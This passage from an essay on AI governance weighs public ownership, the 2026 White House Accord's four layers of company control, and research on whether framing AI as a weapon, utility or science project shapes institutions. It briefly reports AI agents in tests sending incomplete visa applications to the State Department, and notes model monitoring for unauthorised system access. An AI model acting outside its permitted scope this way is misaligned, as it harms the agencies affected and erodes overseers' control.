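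- Tax: $21
- Dividend on a 5 percent stake: 0.05 × $79 = $3.95

The stake would increase the government's income from the company by less than a fifth. It could be worth more if the share price rose long before the company made a profit, because the government could then sell its shares. But if each share had one vote, the government would have only 5 percent of the votes.

Ownership would also give the government a financial interest in a company it has to regulate. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted and licensed nuclear reactors. An independent fund could hold the shares to keep the two roles apart, but the public would still lose money whenever a regulator delayed a profitable product.

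Some people have called for a publicly owned AI company modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal electricity company. It could run its own data centres and sell computing time or access to models at low prices. The public could also compare its costs with private companies' prices. Private companies would probably object, as electric companies did in the 1930s, that a public competitor has cheaper capital and pays less tax.

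The need for a public AI company is less obvious than the need for farm electricity was in 1933. Most people with an internet connection can already use AI, often for free. A public company would make more sense for customers whom the market serves badly, such as researchers who need a lot of computing power for work that earns no money. It would also have to keep spending, because the Centre for Future Generations expects AI chips to last about four years, whereas a dam lasts for generations.

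### The White House Accord

The US government has so far adopted none of these proposals. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which officials could examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

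Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and prevents them from entering computer systems without permission.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
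4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and sees that the company acts on them.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the Accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". The government does not appoint the auditors or prescribe a common testing method, and the companies will meet to develop standards themselves.

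On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The new name did not change who owned, paid for or made decisions about the technology.

| Question | Treaty consortium (MacAskill) | Open investment (Bostrom) | Regulated utility | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Governments, with some private investors | Shareholders around the world | Companies and their shareholders | Companies and their shareholders |
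| Who pays? | Members and investors, then customers | Investors, then customers | Investors, then customers at approved prices | Investors, then customers |
| Who decides? | The United States, with other founders on major matters | Company managers | Managers, within public rules | Company managers |
| Who checks the deciders? | The other founders | The host government and shareholders | A commission and the courts | Internal teams, hired auditors and board committees, by voluntary agreement |
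| Who may know how it works? | The project and its contractors | The company, and officials in part | The company, and the regulator in part | The company, and its auditors in part |
| Who gets the benefits? | Members, and countries in good standing | Shareholders, customers and taxpayers | Customers and shareholders | Customers and shareholders |

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who led the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group will consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations.

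According to Hindustan Times, Clayton pointed to the risk-management models of the SEC and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Both regulators leave businesses in private hands. The SEC makes companies on the stock market publish accounts checked by outside auditors, while the Federal Reserve sends examiners into banks and can order them to change risky practices. Still, the choice of an intelligence chief might suggest that the administration sees AI mainly as a weapon, and the defence secretary is also a member.

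The Accord's auditors and board committees resemble the controls at a publicly traded company, but they lack the legal backing those controls have. An accounting firm that audits such a company must follow public standards and accept inspections by a public board. AI auditors have no comparable rules, so a developer could hire a lenient auditor.

Clayton seems to want more than voluntary promises. He told an interviewer on 17 October that Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat" and that developers are responsible if their products hack a website, according to MeriTalk (2026). He cited incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's AI agents had sent to the State Department during tests. The New York Times counted 20 such applications between May and August. Clayton said the Force was considering whether to make AI companies report such incidents.

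The Force has 120 days to report to Trump, or until about 1 February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. Its tasks under the reported charter also include examining the possible consequences of too much regulation. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, criticised the initiative for lacking a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

The Justice Department announced a separate Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) says the task force will coordinate investigations and prosecutions, including cases of misuse by foreign governments and criminals. It will also advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation". The task force focuses mainly on people who misuse American AI, while Clayton's comments were about the companies that make it.

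Congress may take a larger part in governing AI in 2027. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) predicts that the Democratic majorities elected in November will investigate the technology companies' dealings with the administration. A new law would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

Officials met the six companies again on 3 December and agreed on dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to have its board committee meet to review its compliance.

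## Whether framing causes the choice of institution

Nobody can observe which institution a government would have chosen under a different framing, but psychologists can test the effect of framing on a smaller scale. They describe the same problem in two ways that call for different remedies and ask people what they would do.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky report that they began by asking 28 people about literal beasts and viruses. Everyone who imagined a wild beast preying on a city wanted to capture it, then cage or kill it, while those who imagined a virus infecting a city all wanted to find its source and limit its spread, for instance by teaching residents better hygiene.

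Other people then read a short report about rising crime in an invented city, Addison. One version called crime a beast and the other called it a virus, but both gave the same crime figures. The readers wrote what the city should do, and the researchers sorted the answers into enforcement, such as hiring more police, and social reform, such as improving schools. When the two versions differed by a single word, 71 percent of the "beast" readers proposed enforcement, compared with 54 percent of the "virus" readers. The word made no reliable difference when it came at the end of the report, so it probably worked by changing how readers interpreted the facts that followed it.

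The virus metaphor made reform more popular, but most readers of both versions still wanted enforcement.

People who write their own answers may put down the first idea that occurs to them. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, therefore gave readers a list of policies to choose from. The metaphor still affected their choices, and very few of them thought it had been important.

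Steen and colleagues (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, failed to reproduce the effect in four follow-up experiments. They added a version of the report without a metaphor, and in some experiments they asked for people's preferences before they read it. Reading the report made people favor enforcement more, whether it described crime as a beast, a virus or neither. The original experiments had no neutral version, so they could not have detected this.

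Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* that public opinion on crime had shifted since their first tests. Using new checks on how people saw each policy, they again found that the metaphor had an effect. They may be right, but an effect that depends this much on the year and the answers offered is probably small.

### Experiments on AI

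Few researchers have run similar tests on AI. None seem to have published an experiment in which they described AI to some people as infrastructure, to others as a weapon and to others as a science project, and then asked them all who should own it.

The closest test of whether framing causes the choice of institution is a 2019 American survey, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, by GovAI, a research group on AI governance then based at Oxford. GovAI told all respondents that an AI arms race was beginning between the United States and China. Some then read one of three short news articles. The first argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead, the second quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, and the third quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

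Most of the articles had little effect on respondents' opinions, but the one quoting Musk reduced agreement with more military investment in AI by 27 percent. Many respondents saw no conflict between investing in military AI and cooperating with China. Even respondents who read none of these articles had read about the arms race, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of describing AI as an arms race.

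Other experiments vary whether AI sounds good or bad. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, found that people who read about "social progress" supported AI more than people who read about "Pandora's box" did. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed some of their 2,142 American respondents a message about AI's benefits for the environment. Those who saw it became less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for adopting AI-enabled technology.

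This is good evidence that a short message can change opinions about AI policy. However, a message about environmental benefits also contains information. Someone who learns that a technology does less harm than they had thought has a reason to want less regulation, even if they still see it as the same kind of thing.

The largest set of tests comes from the FrameWorks Institute, an American group that studies public communication. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three survey experiments with 7,867 adults in 2022 and 2023. All the messages were about AI and bias. In interviews, the researchers also tested comparisons of AI to an amplifier, a telescope, a rigged game and other things. None of these comparisons suggests that an army, an electric company or an international laboratory should be in charge.

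*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in seven countries judged hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, with the features of each proposal chosen at random. Respondents preferred public governance to private and international governance to national. People who thought AI was very risky also supported regulation more strongly. But the researchers did not vary how they described AI, so they could not tell whether a different description would have changed respondents' preferences.

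Another recent survey, *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), asked 9,000 people in nine countries about military AI, partly to learn whether they treat it mainly as an extension of the AI they already know. The survey measures framings people already hold, which is useful for planning an experiment but cannot replace one.

### From survey respondents to governments

The results of even a perfect survey experiment would be hard to apply to governments, because opponents there keep offering other descriptions of the technology. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, identifies three prominent frames in American AI policy, which present AI as an economic, a geopolitical or an ethical issue. People who hear all three may be harder to persuade than people who hear only one.

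Officials also need legal authority for whatever they choose, while someone answering a survey only has to tick a box.

American polls suggest that the public and the government can continue to frame AI very differently. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that most voters in an April 2026 survey preferred stricter rules for AI even if China might take the lead. The firm had found much the same among 2,299 registered voters a year earlier. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports a similar result from a poll for a coalition of artists' groups, which has an interest in limits on AI. Yet American officials have used the race with China as a central argument for their policies. So changing how voters frame AI would not necessarily change the institutions that govern it.

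Framing could also have a stronger effect inside a government than in a survey, because a few people make the decisions and may all hear the same advice. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, for example, reports that after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, some senior officials in the Biden administration came to believe that AGI was near, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. American policy then concentrated on slowing China by restricting its access to advanced chips. But the government had imposed its first broad controls on those chips in October 2022, so these ideas can only have strengthened an existing policy.

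Officials use comparisons among themselves. An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation describes how officials in President Johnson's administration argued in 1965 over which past crisis Vietnam resembled. They considered several, including Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, and the Korean War. If comparisons were only for the public, officials would have had little reason to argue about them in private. However, someone who already favoured sending troops could have picked Munich to win over a colleague.

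### Security threats and exceptional measures

One account of how framing works inside governments is securitisation theory, which the political scientists Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver helped to develop in the 1990s. It treats "security" as a claim that people make about a subject, and asks what they can do once others accept it:

1. An official or another person with authority declares that something threatens the survival of the state, or of something else people value.
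2. The people whose agreement matters, such as legislators or voters, accept the claim.
3. The government can then take measures that they would normally refuse, such as secrecy, emergency powers or spending with little scrutiny.

The theory applies to real threats as well as imaginary ones. It explains why two equally serious dangers can lead to different measures if people accept one as a matter of survival and regard the other as ordinary politics.

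*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies the idea to the United States by analysing 25 speeches and other statements. Such texts are good evidence of what officials claimed, but show less about whether anyone accepted it. Counting the emergency measure as proof of acceptance is circular, because the measure is what the theory is supposed to explain. Private letters, votes and changes of mind would be better evidence of acceptance.

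Securitisation also doesn't determine which exceptional measure a government will take. The comparison with a weapons race has led some people to call for a Manhattan Project, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes officials and companies using the same comparison to argue against regulating AI companies. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation". A government that accepts this argument may exempt private companies from rules instead of taking control of them. Both responses treat the usual rules as dispensable, but the government makes the decisions if it takes control, while companies make them if they are exempted.

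A security framing can also change the situation it describes. Rendall and colleagues think the story of an AI race could push China into racing, which would give American officials a real rival to point to. A historian who looked only at the later years would see a policy that matched American interests and miss that the framing had helped create those interests.

### The choice of lead ministry

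In the other account, a framing helps decide which ministry takes charge, and the ministry then does what it knows how to do, using its existing legal powers, standard documents and list of experts.

Suppose a government wants to control a powerful AI model but has not decided how. Its defence ministry would probably offer the developer a contract and vet the staff. A trade ministry would look at export licences, and a research ministry would invite universities to apply for grants. Each would use a legal template it already had. An international laboratory could be left out without anyone arguing against it, because none of the officials involved would have set one up before.

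In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, Maas (2023) reviews how metaphors affect technology policy and gives two examples that fit this account. In the first, the American armed forces came to describe the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict like land, sea, air and space. He argues that this expanded the military's role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. In the second, describing AI systems as products makes product safety law look like the natural way to regulate them. Such law may miss dangers that arise while a company is still developing a system, and harms to basic rights that do not resemble an injury to a consumer.

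The case of Cyber Command suggests that framing affects the choice of institution, but events also pushed the government in the same direction. In 2008 malicious software got into classified military networks, which gave the Defense Department a reason to reorganise regardless of how it described the internet. The product example has a similar weakness. The European Union has more power over trade in its single market than over most other subjects, so its lawyers might have chosen product rules even if nobody had thought of AI as a product.

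This account can be checked against ordinary paperwork, because invitations, drafts and minutes record who attended and whose law the drafters copied. In 1961, for example, Edward Welsh did not think to invite the Commerce Department to discuss a satellite company. But the order of events matters here too, because people may start to see a technology as military only after a defence ministry has taken it over.

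### Framings chosen for their consequences

People who promote a framing often know what they want from it. In *How to lobby for large international science projects*, Rüland summarises her 2025 study in *Minerva* of the European scientists behind one version of "CERN for AI". They began to argue for it in 2017 and founded an organisation, now called CAIRNE, in 2018. They wanted public money, close links to industry, and a central laboratory with a network of research groups around it. They believed European research was too scattered and too short of computing power to keep up with the United States and China.

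CAIRNE won over members of the European Parliament, placed articles in newspapers and organised events. It presented the laboratory as a matter for the whole EU, because no single member state could probably afford it alone. Several of Rüland's interviewees thought CERN's famous name was, in principle, a useful brand for such a project.

The name also drew criticism. ELLIS, another group of researchers competing for the same limited funds, wanted a network modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. Critics, including ELLIS members, said that computers for AI research, unlike a particle collider, need not be in one place. They also called the label misleading because the political conditions that had helped to create CERN no longer existed. Rüland finds it ironic that supporters of the molecular biology laboratory had once promoted it under a French name that imitated CERN's.

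ELLIS made a sound technical point, but it also had a rival bid. Scientists on both sides chose a historical model that matched the organisation they wanted to run.

Commission President von der Leyen adopted CAIRNE's comparison with CERN, but Hoos and Irgens complain in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of what is needed. Both sit on CAIRNE's board, so they are judging the Commission against their own proposal. Their complaint is still useful evidence that the label alone did not determine the institution, because otherwise Europe would have built something much more like CERN.

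Maas finds the same kind of choice in disputes over legal responsibility. Social media firms have resisted being called "media companies" and prefer "technology companies", because different rules may apply to each. Artists suing the makers of image generators have called the programs "collage tools" that store compressed copies of their work. Others have compared such a program to an art inspector who takes measurements, a comparison that would make copyright infringement harder to prove. Maas lists 55 analogies for AI, so people with an interest in the outcome have many to choose from.

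A strategic framing can still have an effect. Companies would probably not argue about a label if they expected judges to ignore it. Showing that a framing made no difference would require evidence that its audience would have reached the same decision without it.

Maas also describes a case in which a framing seems to have had an effect only where it did not threaten a powerful interest. In the early 1950s, Soviet ideologists condemned cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as a bourgeois pseudoscience. Philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines, and Soviet researchers came to treat computers as tools for thinking instead of machines that might think, which held back Soviet work on AI. But the campaign did not affect the early development of computers, which the state and the armed forces valued highly.

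Researchers use historical comparisons more flexibly than campaigners do. The works in Hatz's review of nuclear analogies draw concepts and warnings from nuclear history, as well as models to copy. Most of those that discuss an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA also describe the limits of that model, including the IAEA's difficulties with enforcement. Thinking about AI in nuclear terms therefore led these researchers to examine a nuclear institution and find problems with it.

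Hatz also notices that the comparisons have changed. Earlier works focused mostly on the 1940s, when scientists were trying to foresee a new technology, while many recent ones focus on later treaties and safety rules. She thinks this reflects AI's rapid development. If so, the state of the technology influenced the choice of analogy, as the rival explanation predicts. But Hatz selected works that engage closely with nuclear history, written by scholars with time to examine the comparison. A minister who says "Manhattan Project" in a speech may never consider the objections to it.

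### What the rival explanations predict

The rival to framing is really a group of explanations, and each makes predictions that the historical cases can contradict.

Cost is the simplest alternative explanation. If a project costs more than any one country can pay, governments have a reason to share the cost, which is how Chatham House explains CERN. Private investors may pay for a project that has customers, but a government has to pay alone for one that has neither customers nor partners. An arrangement that exists mainly to share the cost should weaken if the cost falls.

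If the risk of misuse explains the choice of institution, then technologies that outsiders could use to do more harm would be expected to have fewer owners and more secrecy. We would also expect a government to control the dangerous uses separately from the harmless ones if it can separate them.

Ease of copying concerns what an outsider needs in order to use the technology. Owners can publish results freely if using them takes a huge machine, but they have to guard anything that works as soon as someone copies it. Some works in Hatz's review recommend controlling AI through chips because chips are physical objects that come from a few suppliers. The same works concede that releasing a trained model's weights could undermine these controls, and that this has no close parallel in nuclear technology.

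Bargaining power depends on who can manage without the others. The party with the best alternative to an agreement should get the most votes and the largest share of the benefits, and should lose some of these when other parties find alternatives. One study that Hatz reviews explains two nuclear negotiations this way. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb.

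Finally, a technology's current owner has an advantage over would-be owners, because a takeover requires money, legal authority and skilled people. If this explanation is right, the first owner will usually keep the technology, however people later describe it.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Officials who share a framing overlook workable arrangements that do not fit it | Officials discuss those arrangements early, or adopt the framing after making their choice |
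| Cost | Governments share what none can afford alone, and investors pay where there are customers | Governments share something that each could easily afford |
| Risk of misuse | More dangerous technologies have fewer owners and stricter secrecy | A government leaves a very dangerous technology open, or keeps a harmless one secret |
| Ease of copying | Owners guard what outsiders could use at once, and publish the rest | Owners publish something that a rival could immediately use against them |
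| Bargaining power | Votes and benefits go to those who can manage without the others | A party gives up control while it could still act alone at little cost |
| Present holder | The first owner keeps the technology unless someone pays, forces or persuades it to give way | Ownership changes soon after a reframing, without payment, force or the owner's consent |

These explanations often predict the same outcome. Suppose a technology is expensive and dangerous, has no customers, and already belongs to a government. We would expect the government to keep it because of its cost, the risk of misuse, the advantage of the present holder, or the weapon framing. Such a case would not favor one explanation over the others.

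Cases in which only the framing changes are more informative, but clean examples are rare. If a country reframed a technology while its cost and dangers stayed the same, and the institutions governing it then changed, framing would be part of the cause.
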